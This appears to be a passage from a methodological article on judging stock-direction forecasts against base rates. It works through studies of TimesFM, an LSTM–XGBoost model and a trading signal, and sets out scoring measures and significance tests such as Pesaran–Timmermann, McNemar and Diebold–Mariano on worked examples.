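Cheung's benchmark began with an adaptation of Google's TimesFM to stock prices using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. The first adapted model had 77.8% directional accuracy on about 45 test windows. Later versions, one for each industry sector, fell towards 50%. Cheung was suspicious of the high result, partly because an earlier study of a similar model had found only about 54% at short horizons.

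To see what had produced the high number, Cheung trained a model on data from 2014 to 2023, when the market mostly rose, and tested it on data from 2024 to 2026 for stocks it had not trained on.

| Horizon (trading days) | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up rule | 68.4% | 62.9% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Adapted model | 55.9% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| Excess accuracy (points) | −12.5 | −10.3 | −10.6 | −7.8 |

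The model was less accurate than the always-up rule at every horizon. At 128 days it scored 62.6%, the same score expected from a forecaster with no skill who said "up" at random 81% of the time. The high base rate of rises therefore accounts for all of the model's margin over 50%.

Cheung then built a stricter test on two groups of stocks, 100 from the NASDAQ-100 and 501 from the S&P 500, with daily prices from 2005 to the start of 2026. In this "walk-forward" test, the training period always ends before the test period begins, and it gets longer each round. In the first round, the model trained on 2005 to 2019, used 2019 to 2020 to decide when to stop training, and forecast 2020 to 2022. The second round tested it on 2022–2024 and the third on 2024–2026. Within each sector, Cheung kept about a fifth of the stocks out of training, and the figures below come from those stocks.

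The table gives excess accuracy in percentage points. The "pooled" model is a single adapted model for all stocks, and the "original" model is TimesFM without adaptation.

| Horizon (trading days) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ-100, pooled | +3.6 | +6.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, original | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −15.1 |
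| S&P 500, pooled | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, one model per sector | −3.1 | −3.6 | −3.9 | +0.1 | −4.5 | −4.4 | −5.9 |
| S&P 500, original | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

The pooled model's excess accuracy is close to zero at most horizons, and its confidence intervals include zero at all of them. The large 6.1-point edge at four days is probably noise, because it comes from only 24 stocks and the same method had an excess accuracy of −0.9 on the larger S&P 500 group. The original model was worse than the always-up rule everywhere.

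Cheung registered in advance a test of whether sector models would beat the pooled model on S&P 500 stocks 128 days ahead. They did worse, with significantly larger forecast errors in two of the three test periods. Cheung's explanation, which seems likely, is that each sector model had much less training data.

Adapting the model reduced its price errors. On the S&P 500 stocks, the mean absolute error fell from 16.31 to 15.15, compared with 15.56 for the always-up baseline. On the NASDAQ-100 stocks, it fell from 26.44 to 25.15, compared with 24.91 for the baseline. Cheung considers the adapted model and the baseline tied.

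Cheung lists most of the study's limitations. Both groups contain companies that were in the index at the end. Companies that did badly had already dropped out, which raises the base rate. Cheung trained each model with only one random seed. At 128 days, the pooled model and the always-up rule disagreed on too few forecasts for a useful McNemar's test, which the next section explains. The study is strong evidence against an 80% hit rate, but it can't rule out the edge of about one percentage point that larger studies have found at short horizons.

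### A hit rate of 97.6%

Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reported an even higher score in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*. In their model, an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, condenses 60 days of market data into 64 numbers. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, then combines these with 14 standard chart indicators to forecast the return. They trained the model on 14 large US companies, using data from 2010 onwards and a test period that ended in June 2016.

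| Horizon (trading days) | Hybrid model | Always-up rule | Excess accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −2.9 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −8.0 |
| 252 (1 year) | 84.9% | 91.2% | −6.3 |
| 365 (nearly 1.5 years) | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 |

Mostafa and colleagues make this comparison themselves and conclude that the accuracy figures are not evidence of skill. In their abstract, they still call the gap above the base rate at short horizons the more informative signal, but the table shows no such gap.

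The drift formula gives a base rate of 73% at 365 days for the index in the first table. The measured rate of 97.8% is much higher because the sample consists of well-known companies in a rising market. Forecasts for successive days also cover almost the same 365 days, so one long rise counts as many hits. A later section covers this overlap.

The results for individual stocks at 30 days show how a model can match the base rate without learning anything. The researchers also tested the LSTM and XGBoost separately, and on 12 of the 14 stocks the two hit rates add up to exactly 100%. On Goldman Sachs, for example, XGBoost scored 38.7% and the LSTM 61.3%. The simplest explanation is that XGBoost forecast a rise every time and the LSTM forecast a fall every time. If so, their overall hit rates, 59.2% for XGBoost and 40.1% for the LSTM, mostly measure how often these stocks rose, and the gap between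 them doesn't show which model is better at forecasting direction.

Mostafa and colleagues suggest forecasting which stocks will do better than others instead of which will rise, which would remove most of the effect of market drift. But 50% still wouldn't be exactly the right benchmark, because a few stocks with very large gains pull up the average and leave more than half of stocks below it.

### A signal that worked in a falling market

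A signal's hit rate can swing sharply when the market changes direction. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model*, the chart-reading study from the previous section, covers NASDAQ-100 futures from January 2022 to July 2026. The method assumes that large institutions briefly push the price out of its evening range before moving it the other way. It predicts "down" if the price breaks above the evening's high between 2 and 5 a.m. New York time, and "up" if the price breaks below the evening's low in that window. A prediction is correct if the price at 4 p.m. is on the predicted side of the midpoint of the evening range.

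The "down" signal was right 59.0% of the time in 2022, when the market fell, but only 30% to 37% of the time in each year from 2023 to 2025. The S&P 500 fell on 57.0% of days in 2022, so always predicting a fall would have done about as well on that index. Someone who tested only the 61 signals from 2022 could therefore have mistaken the effect of a falling market for skill.

The study also split the 484 signal days by trend, according to whether the price was above or below its recent average. Its counts show what share of days in each trend closed up or down, and that share is a fairer baseline than 50%.

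| Trend | Signal | Hit rate | Share of all signal days in that trend that went the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | "up" | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Up | "down" | 24.8% | 30.6% |
| Down | "up" | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Down | "down" | 70.8% | 70.6% |

The 61.6% and 70.8% accuracies are both significantly above 50%, but the first is almost eight points below its base rate and the second equals its base rate. The study also concludes that the signal contains no information about direction beyond the trend.

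The trend shares are suspiciously high. A trader who knew the trend beforehand could follow it and be right about 70% of the time, far above any believable accuracy for next-day forecasts. The trend label may have used the same day's closing price, in which case nobody could have known the trend when the signal appeared.

The scoring rule also makes 50% the wrong benchmark. A "down" signal appears when the price is near the top of the evening range, but it counts as correct only if the price finishes below the middle of that range. A price that moved at random from there would finish above the middle more than half the time. This is probably partly why both signals scored below 50%, at 46.9% for "up" and 39.9% for "down".

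### Excess accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

All three remedies use the same four counts. Let $TP$ be the number of rises that a model called correctly, $FN$ the rises it called as falls, $TN$ the falls it called correctly and $FP$ the falls it called as rises, with $n$ forecasts in total. Excess accuracy is the model's hit rate minus that of the always-up rule:

$$\frac{TP+TN}{n}-\frac{TP+FN}{n}=\frac{TN-FN}{n}$$

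Excess accuracy is a model's accuracy minus that of a rule that always predicts a rise. The two differ only when the model predicts a fall, so excess accuracy equals the number of correct "down" calls minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of forecasts. It is positive only if more than half of the model's "down" calls are right.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of rises called correctly and the share of falls called correctly:

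$$BA=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on rises and falls, is 50% for any forecast that always predicts the same direction. It is the Kuipers score from earlier, rescaled so that a forecast with no skill scores 50% instead of zero.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and actual signs. With $b$ for the base rate and $q$ for the share of forecasts that said "up", it is

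$$MCC=\frac{TP/n-bq}{\sqrt{b(1-b)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the share of forecasts that were correct "up" calls, minus the share expected if the calls had nothing to do with the moves. The MCC runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no skill. If a model always predicts "up", the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the MCC is usually reported as zero. *CARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses balanced accuracy and the MCC to catch models that have collapsed into giving one answer every time. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends the MCC for data with unequal classes because plain accuracy can make a model look better than it is.

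The table gives five invented forecasters the same 100 periods, with 70 rises and 30 falls.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Excess accuracy (points) | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "up" | 70% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | −20 | 50% | 0 |
| Says "up" at random 80% of the time | 62% | −8 | 50% | 0 |
| Calls 38 falls, 18 correctly | 68% | −2 | 66% | 0.30 |
| Calls 5 falls, 4 correctly | 73% | +3 | 56% | 0.25 |

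The scores for the coin and the random forecaster are expected values. The fourth forecaster has real information, since it catches 60% of the falls and wrongly calls only 29% of the rises as falls. Balanced accuracy is the better measure of whether calls contain information. The fourth forecaster's excess accuracy is negative because 20 of its 38 "down" calls were wrong. The fifth forecaster misses 26 of the 30 falls but has the best accuracy. If every move is the same size, a trader who bets on each call makes more money with the fifth forecaster than with the fourth or with the always-up rule. Excess accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether calls are worth following.

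Excess accuracy also depends on the market in the test period. A forecaster who said "down" every day in 2022 would have had an excess accuracy of 14 points on the S&P 500. Using the better of "always up" and "always down" as the baseline removes this advantage, but that baseline is chosen in hindsight and can be unfairly hard to beat in a short test. Over 20 forecasts of a stock that rises half the time, the better of the two scores about 59% on average. The "always down" forecaster would also get no credit under balanced accuracy or the MCC.

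Balanced accuracy is also less reliable when one direction is rare. In the example with 70 rises, one more correct fall adds 1.7 points, while one more correct rise adds 0.7. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) advises against balanced accuracy when classes are extremely unequal, because it gives too much weight to the smaller one. At a base rate of 97.8%, as in the 365-day test above, 1,000 forecasts would include only 22 falls. For a forecaster who guesses by coin flip, the standard error of balanced accuracy would be 5.4 points, almost all of it from those 22 falls, compared with 1.6 for plain accuracy.

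The MCC is harder to read because it isn't a percentage, and good values for stock forecasts look tiny. When a market rises half the time and a model predicts "up" half the time, the MCC is twice the directional accuracy minus one, so an excellent accuracy of 53% gives an MCC of 0.06. The MCC also penalises a model that rarely predicts "down". If the fifth forecaster in the table had been right on all five of its "down" predictions, its MCC would still have been only 0.35.

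None of the three measures distinguishes successful timing from a lucky guess about which stocks will do well. Suppose one stock rises in 70 of 100 periods and another in 40 of 100, and a model always says "up" for the first and "down" for the second. Its accuracy is 65% against a base rate of 55%. Its excess accuracy is 10 points, its balanced accuracy 65% and its MCC 0.30, which all look excellent for 200 forecasts. But the model made only two decisions, and coin flips would get both right a quarter of the time. Calculating the measures separately for each stock reveals the lack of timing skill, because balanced accuracy is then 50% for both.

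Researchers can make all of these checks possible by reporting two more numbers beside directional accuracy: the base rate $b$ and the "up" share $q$. With an accuracy of $a$, and no zero moves or zero forecasts, the share of all forecasts that were correct "up" calls is

$$\frac{a+b+q-1}{2}$$

and the other three counts follow by subtraction. For the fourth forecaster in the table, this is (0.68 + 0.70 + 0.62 − 1)/2, or 50 of the 100 forecasts.

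## The significance tests, worked on one record

Suppose a model forecasts the next-day direction of a stock index on 250 days, about a year of trading. The counts below are invented.

| | Index rose | Index fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast up | 102 | 68 | 170 |
| Forecast down | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 110 | 250 |

The model has 102 + 42 = 144 hits, so its directional accuracy is 57.6%. The always-up rule has 140 hits, or 56%. Four standard tests give this record p-values of 0.010, 0.043, 0.032 and 0.33. The p-values differ mostly because the tests assume different scores for a forecaster without skill. All four are one-sided, so only a good record counts as evidence of skill, and all assume the days are independent.

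### The binomial test

The null hypothesis is that every forecast has a 50% chance of being a hit. The p-value is the chance of getting at least 144 heads in 250 coin flips, about 0.010 by the exact binomial formula given earlier.

Coin flips would average 125 hits with a standard deviation of 7.9, so this record is 2.4 standard deviations above average. Rejecting the null hypothesis means the model's true hit rate is probably above 50%, which is weak evidence of skill in a market that rises more often than it falls. Always predicting a rise also passes the test, with a p-value of 0.033 on the same days.

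A forecaster without information who says "up" on a share $q$ of days, in a market with base rate $b$, has an expected hit rate of

$$h_*=bq+(1-b)(1-q)$$

The hit rate expected by chance equals 50% only if $b$ or $q$ is one half. With the 56% base rate and 68% "up" share in the example, it is 52.2%. If the true chance of a rise is 56%, a forecaster who says "up" at random 68% of the time gets the 139 hits needed for significance in about 15% of years. The always-up rule gets them in about 58% of years, although the test is meant to pass unskilled forecasters at most 5% of the time.

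Replacing 50% with 56% in the binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.33. This treats the base rate as a known constant, but it was estimated from the same 250 days, so McNemar's test is the proper way to make the comparison.

### Henriksson–Merton and Fisher's exact test

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, wanted to test fund managers who forecast whether stocks will beat a riskless investment. The same method works for rises and falls. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the forecaster says "down" before a fall, and $p_2$ the chance that the forecaster says "up" before a rise. The null hypothesis is

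$$p_1+p_2=1$$

A perfect forecaster has $p_1+p_2=2$. The sum is 1 for a forecaster who always says "up" ($p_1=0$, $p_2=1$) and for one who says "down" at random on 32% of days ($p_1=0.32$, $p_2=0.68$). When the sum is 1, a "down" call is equally likely before a fall and before a rise, so hearing one doesn't help an investor predict which will follow.

In the example, the model correctly predicted 42 of the 110 falls (38.2%) and 102 of the 140 rises (72.9%). These two rates add up to 111.0%. The Kuipers score is the excess over 100%, here 11 percentage points.

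To get a p-value, call the number of falls $N_1$, the number of rises $N_2$, the total $N$ and the number of "down" calls $m$. Under the null hypothesis, the forecaster says "down" with the same unknown probability before falls and before rises. Once the total number of "down" calls is fixed, that probability cancels out. The chance that exactly $x$ of the "down" calls are correct is then

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{N_1}{x}\binom{N_2}{m-x}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

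This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes the number of falls among 80 cards drawn at random from a set of 250, one for each day. The calculation is the same as Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables that keeps both margins fixed, here the number of rises and the number of "up" calls.

The expected number of correct "down" calls is 80 × 110/250 = 35.2, and the model made 42. Adding up the probabilities of 42 or more correct calls gives a p-value of 0.043. With 41 correct calls the p-value would be 0.074, so one fewer correct call would make the record not significant at the 5% level.

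For long records, Henriksson and Merton suggest a normal approximation that uses the variance of the same distribution:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{m\,N_1N_2\,(N-m)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

The standard deviation here is 3.67, so the record is 1.85 standard deviations above average. They found the approximation excellent for samples as small as 50, provided that rises and falls are about equally common and "up" and "down" calls are too. Computers now make the exact calculation easy, so there is little reason to approximate.

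Rejecting this null hypothesis means that the calls and the moves are related, but the model may still be no more accurate than the always-up rule.

Henriksson and Merton favor a one-sided test, arguing that a rational forecaster would notice systematically wrong forecasts and reverse them. This argument is more convincing for human forecasters than for software. A two-sided test can detect systematically wrong forecasts like those Rahimikia and colleagues found, but it needs a stronger record than a one-sided test to detect ordinary skill.

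They also say that $p_1$ and $p_2$ can change over time as long as their sum stays the same, but the forecaster's preference for "up" must also be unrelated to how often each stock rises, or how often prices rise in each period. In the previous section's example with two stocks, a model always said "up" for one stock, which rose in 70 of 100 periods, and "down" for the other, which rose in 40. The sum is 1 for each stock, but pooling the 200 forecasts gives a p-value of about 0.00002.

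Henriksson and Merton also offer a regression for managers who publish returns but not forecasts. A manager who can time the market holds more stock before rises than before falls, so the fund has more exposure to the market when the market rises. Suppose the manager is fully invested after an "up" call and holds only cash after a "down" call. With the counts above, the fund's expected exposure is 0.73 in rising markets and 0.62 in falling ones. The gap of 0.11 is again $p_1+p_2-1$. The regression estimates this gap, but unlike the test on forecasts, it requires assumptions about how the market prices securities.

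### Pesaran–Timmermann

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, developed the most widely used test of direction and applied it to surveys of British and French manufacturers. The null hypothesis is that the hit rate $h$ is no higher than it would be if the forecasts and the moves were independent. That expected rate is $h_*$ from the formula above, calculated from the observed shares:

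$$h_*=0.56\times0.68+0.44\times0.32=0.5216$$

The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, gives the test statistic as

$$S=\frac{h-h_*}{\sqrt{v-w}}$$

with

$$v=\frac{h_*(1-h_*)}{n},\qquad w=\frac{(2b-1)^2q(1-q)+(2q-1)^2b(1-b)}{n}$$

The term $v$ is the variance of a hit rate whose true value is $h_*$. The term $w$ corrects for the fact that $h_*$ is itself an estimate from the same days. Here $v$ is 0.000998 and $w$ is 0.000140, so

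$$S=\frac{0.576-0.5216}{\sqrt{0.000858}}=\frac{0.0544}{0.0293}=1.86$$

For a one-sided test, this gives a p-value of 0.032. The original formula also subtracts a term proportional to $1/n^2$, but this changes $S$ only in the third decimal place. By default, statsmodels runs a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value to 0.063. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide for spreadsheet users, describes the test as one-sided. Two researchers could therefore run the same test on the same record and disagree about whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

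The variance simplifies to

$$v-w=\frac{4\,b(1-b)\,q(1-q)}{n}$$

and this means that

$$S=\text{MCC}\times\sqrt{n}$$

where the MCC is the Matthews correlation between predicted and actual signs. In the example, 0.1175 × 15.81 = 1.86. So anyone who knows the MCC and the number of forecasts can calculate the test in one step.

The normal approximation to the Henriksson–Merton test equals the MCC times $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the test is almost identical to Pesaran–Timmermann. Their p-values differ because the exact Henriksson–Merton calculation includes the full probability of the observed result, which makes it cautious. A common compromise, the mid-p value, includes only half of that probability. The Fisher mid-p value is 0.033, close to Pesaran–Timmermann's 0.032.

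With only two directions, $S^2$ is also the usual chi-squared statistic for independence. The tests differ with three or more categories, such as "up", "down" and "unchanged", because forecasts can be related to outcomes without producing extra hits, for example if "unchanged" calls tend to come before rises. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that independence implies their null hypothesis but not the other way round, and that the chi-squared test is generally more conservative.

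*XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation* reports 65.15% directional accuracy on Nepal's stock index and a Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of 4.82. If rises and falls were about equally common, the MCC is about 0.30, which together with that statistic implies roughly 250 test forecasts. The paper also gives a confidence interval of 0.152 to 0.258 for R². At the midpoint, the arcsine law gives an accuracy of 65%, which is consistent with the reported accuracy. A small market may well be easier to predict than the American one, but accuracy this high could also come from information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast, and a significance test can't distinguish the two.

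The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is undefined if all the forecasts, or all the actual moves, have the same sign, because the calculation then divides zero by zero. tstests' *Directional Accuracy Tests*, a manual page for an R package, warns that the function doesn't work with constant forecasts. Giving the software prices instead of price changes is a related mistake, because prices are always positive and every day then counts as a rise.

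The statistic is also unreliable when the forecasts are nearly constant. Suppose a model forecasts a fall on three of the 250 days and is right each time. The Pesaran–Timmermann test gives a p-value of 0.025, but the exact p-value is about 0.08, the probability that three days drawn at random would all be falls. The test's reliability depends more on the smallest of the table's four row and column totals than on the number of days.

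In *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, Liu, Bu and colleagues simulated unpredictable returns and checked how often the test rejected at the 5% level. It rejected only 1.2% of the time with 150 forecasts and 4.8% with 900. The simulated series rose in about 62% of periods, so the forecasts were probably "up" nearly every time, which gave the test little variation to use.

Another simulation used returns with real predictability. Each return equalled 0.1256 times the previous one plus noise, so a forecaster who knew this rule would have been right about 54% of the time. The simulated forecaster had to estimate the rule from the previous 100 observations. The test detected the predictability 7% of the time with 150 forecasts and 29% with 900. With 900 forecasts, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 54% would pass a binomial test more than three quarters of the time. Most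 of the difference probably comes from having to estimate the rule, since the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.1, nearly as large as the true coefficient.

### McNemar's test against the always-up rule

McNemar's test compares two forecasters on the same days. The model and the always-up rule agree on the 170 days when the model predicts "up", so those days don't help determine which is more accurate. On the other 80 days, exactly one of them is right. The model is right on 42 and the always-up rule on 38.

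The null hypothesis is that each forecaster is equally likely to be right on the days when they disagree. With $c$ days on which only the model is right and $d$ on which only the rule is right, the statistic is

$$z=\frac{c-d}{\sqrt{c+d}}=\frac{42-38}{\sqrt{80}}=0.45$$

The p-value is 0.33, far too high to reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the model was more accurate than the always-up rule. For significance, the model would need 48 correct "down" calls out of 80, which would give a directional accuracy of 62.4% at the same base rate.

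The exact version of the test, a binomial test on the 80 days, gives a p-value of 0.37, and the mid-p version gives 0.33. The choice of version matters more in short records. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version rejects a true null hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

| Version | Average rejection rate (nominal 5%) | Highest |
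|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The exact version is needlessly conservative and misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, or the normal approximation if small violations of the 5% limit are acceptable. They advise against the continuity correction that many textbooks add to the approximation, because it makes the test about as conservative as the exact one. In one of their examples, eight of 21 patients changed status, seven of them in the same direction. The two-sided p-value was 0.034 with the approximation, 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p.

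The number of disagreements limits how small the p-value can be, however long the record is. If a model and the always-up rule disagree on only three forecasts and the model is right on all three, the one-sided exact p-value is still 1/8. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least five disagreements, and a two-sided test needs six. In Cheung's NASDAQ-100 tests at 128 trading days, the three test periods had 3, 10 and 10 disagreements, so a significant result was impossible in the first and very unlikely in the other two.

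### One record, four p-values

All four tests can be written as the gap between the model's hit rate and the score expected without skill, divided by the standard error of that gap.

| Test | Score without skill | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 50% | 7.6 | 3.2 | 2.40 | 0.010 |
| Henriksson–Merton | 52.2% | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.85 | 0.043 |
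| Pesaran–Timmermann | 52.2% | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.86 | 0.032 |
| McNemar, against always-up | 56% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The index rose on 60.0% of days after an "up" call and 47.5% of days after a "down" call. The Henriksson–Merton and Pesaran–Timmermann tests check whether those two rates differ. The 12.5-point difference is fairly good evidence that the calls contain information. McNemar's test checks whether the 47.5% rate is below 50%, the condition for positive excess accuracy.

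A model can therefore pass one test and fail another without contradiction. One of the invented forecasters in the previous section predicted 38 falls in 100 periods and was right about 18 of them, in a market that rose 70% of the time. Its Pesaran–Timmermann p-value is 0.0015, but its McNemar p-value against the always-up rule is 0.63, since most of its "down" predictions were wrong. An investor could still use these predictions to decide how much stock to hold, because the chance of a rise is much lower after a "down" prediction.

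The next table keeps the percentages of the worked record and changes only its length.

| Test | 125 days | 250 days | 500 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 |
| Henriksson–Merton | 0.13 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| Pesaran–Timmermann | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| McNemar, against always-up | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

At half a year, none of the tests reaches the 5% level. After four years, there is very strong evidence that the calls contain information, but still only weak evidence that the model beats the always-up rule. If the percentages stayed the same, McNemar's test would need about 3,400 trading days, or 13.5 years, to reach the 5% level.

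The Henriksson–Merton test is the safest choice for testing whether a model contains information about direction in a short record, because it is exact. McNemar's test is the right one for testing whether the model beats the always-up rule. The binomial test against 50% is suitable only when rises and falls, or "up" and "down" calls, are about equally common. Researchers should choose the test before they see the results, for reasons given in the later section on selection.

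### Anatolyev–Gerko: counting the size of moves

In *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, Anatolyev and Gerko (2005) replaced hits with the returns of a trader who follows the sign of every forecast. The test compares the trader's average return with that of someone who buys and sells short at random, in the same proportions as the trader. The null hypothesis is that past information doesn't help predict the average return.

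Write $\bar y_{\text{up}}$ and $\bar y_{\text{down}}$ for the average returns after "up" and "down" calls, and $s_y$ for the standard deviation of all returns. The statistic that Liu and colleagues give then simplifies to

$$AG=\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}\;\frac{\bar y_{\text{up}}-\bar y_{\text{down}}}{s_y}$$

This test is nearly the same as an ordinary test of whether two groups have different averages. It requires returns as well as signs, so the table gives three invented sets of returns for the worked record. In each set, every hit has one size and every miss has another.

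| Move on hits | Move on misses | Average after "up" | Average after "down" | AG | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.9% | +0.30% | −0.15% | 3.29 | 0.0005 |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | +0.20% | −0.05% | 1.86 | 0.032 |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | +0.10% | +0.05% | 0.37 | 0.35 |

All three records have 57.6% directional accuracy. If all moves are the same size, the Anatolyev–Gerko statistic equals Pesaran–Timmermann's, but a modest difference in size between hits and misses is enough to make the evidence very strong or to remove it.

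Liu and colleagues also found extra power from using return sizes when they simulated predictable returns. The test that uses return sizes detected the pattern 40% of the time with 900 forecasts, compared with 29% for Pesaran–Timmermann. With 150 forecasts, the rates were only 9% and 7%.

The simple version rejects a true null hypothesis too often when calm and volatile periods alternate, as they do in real markets. Liu and colleagues found rejection rates of 8.3% with 150 forecasts and 7.6% with 900, instead of 5%. Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns*, uses a variance formula with an extra term that allows for returns being more volatile after one kind of call than the other. In simulations of the same kind of market, the one-sided test with this formula rejected a true null between 4.5% and 4.9% of the time for samples of 50 to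 500. The extra term probably fixes most of the problem, though the comparison isn't exact because Anatolyev's version tests for predictability throughout the sample and uses different forecasts.

Anatolyev shows that the two tests belong to one family. The Pesaran–Timmermann test measures whether the sign of the forecast is related to the sign of the return, and the Anatolyev–Gerko test measures whether it is related to the return itself. Anatolyev applied both to weekly returns of 12 Eastern European stock indices, with 266 to 423 weeks each. Ukraine, Lithuania and Estonia showed strong predictability on both tests. The results differed for Poland, where the average return was predictable but the direction was not.

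His simulations also support Christoffersen and Diebold's warning that direction tests would miss the predictability that comes from changing volatility. In a simulated market with changing volatility and a positive average return, the directional test rejected its null hypothesis between 3.4% and 5.5% of the time, about as often as in a market with nothing to predict.

A significant reduction in error doesn't guarantee a significant trading profit. Liu and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the S&P 500 above the riskless rate with 12 economic variables. Several ways of averaging the individual forecasts reduced squared error by 0.7% to 1% compared with the historical average, a statistically significant improvement. Trading on the sign of the averaged forecasts did not earn significantly more than random trading in the same proportions, according to their version of the Anatolyev–Gerko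 test. They conclude that the predictability has no economic value, but the test is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Monthly forecasts of the stock market are usually positive, and when a model rarely predicts a fall, the factor $q(1-q)$ is small and the test has little power.

### Diebold–Mariano: comparing losses

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts by their loss. The null hypothesis is that both have the same expected loss. For each period, take the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other and call the difference $d_t$. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

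$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $k$ is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ periods apart. The covariances matter because forecasts several days ahead cover overlapping days, and they drop out for one-day forecasts. According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), the loss doesn't have to be squared error or even symmetric, and the forecast errors can be non-normal and correlated with each other.

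The first section had a ten-day example in which a model's MSE was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for repeating the last price. The daily differences in squared error, model minus baseline, are −3, 3, −3, 1, −8, −3, 0, −3, 7 and 0. Their average is −0.9 and their variance is 15.09, so the statistic is −0.9/√1.509, or −0.73. A widely used small-sample correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies this by

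$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2k+k(k-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With ten one-day forecasts the factor is 0.95, and the corrected statistic is −0.70. The one-sided p-value is 0.25. A 24% reduction in MSE over ten days is therefore quite compatible with no real improvement.

The Diebold–Mariano test can also use a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With this loss, comparing the model with the always-up rule on the 250-day record gives a statistic of 0.447 in the model's favour, the same as McNemar's to three decimals. For one-day forecasts, McNemar's test is essentially a Diebold–Mariano test on hits and misses.

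With squared or absolute error, the Diebold–Mariano test can detect an improvement even when a model doesn't beat the always-up rule. Cheung used the test to compare the adapted forecasting model with the original on S&P 500 stocks that the model had not trained on. After a correction for the number of tests, the adapted model had significantly smaller errors in 12 of 21 comparisons, but it predicted direction no better than the always-up rule.

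The test is less reliable for long horizons and short records. Its variance estimate includes covariances, some of which can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that the whole estimate is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate. Coroneo and Iacone, in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, offer critical values that keep the error rate correct even with few forecasts.

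### Pretrained models on five US stocks

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, used the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether large forecasting models beat the zero forecast. They tested six pretrained models, including TimesFM, Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai, without further training and compared them with five neural networks that they trained separately on each stock.

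The stocks were Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. Every model forecast the next 20 daily returns from the previous 512. The researchers repeated this from ten starting dates between August 2024 and February 2026, which gave about 200 daily forecasts per stock. They scored the forecasts by MAE, once on ordinary returns and once on log returns, so there were ten tasks.

Pretrained models had the lowest error of any model in eight of the ten tasks, but the best model in a task often had a higher error than simply forecasting zero every day. On Meta, for example, the best model was a locally trained network called iTransformer, and its error was about 5% higher than the zero forecast's.

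For 200 forecasts at a 20-day horizon, the small-sample correction multiplies the test statistic by 0.90. The study reports ten one-sided tests against the zero forecast, two for each stock. Two have p-values below 0.05, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Google, both at 0.042. The other eight p-values range from 0.60 to 0.9999, and in each of those tests the model had a higher error than the zero forecast. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin call the two significant results exploratory because they didn't adjust for the number of tests. They conclude that pretrained models are a useful starting point but rarely beat the zero forecast.

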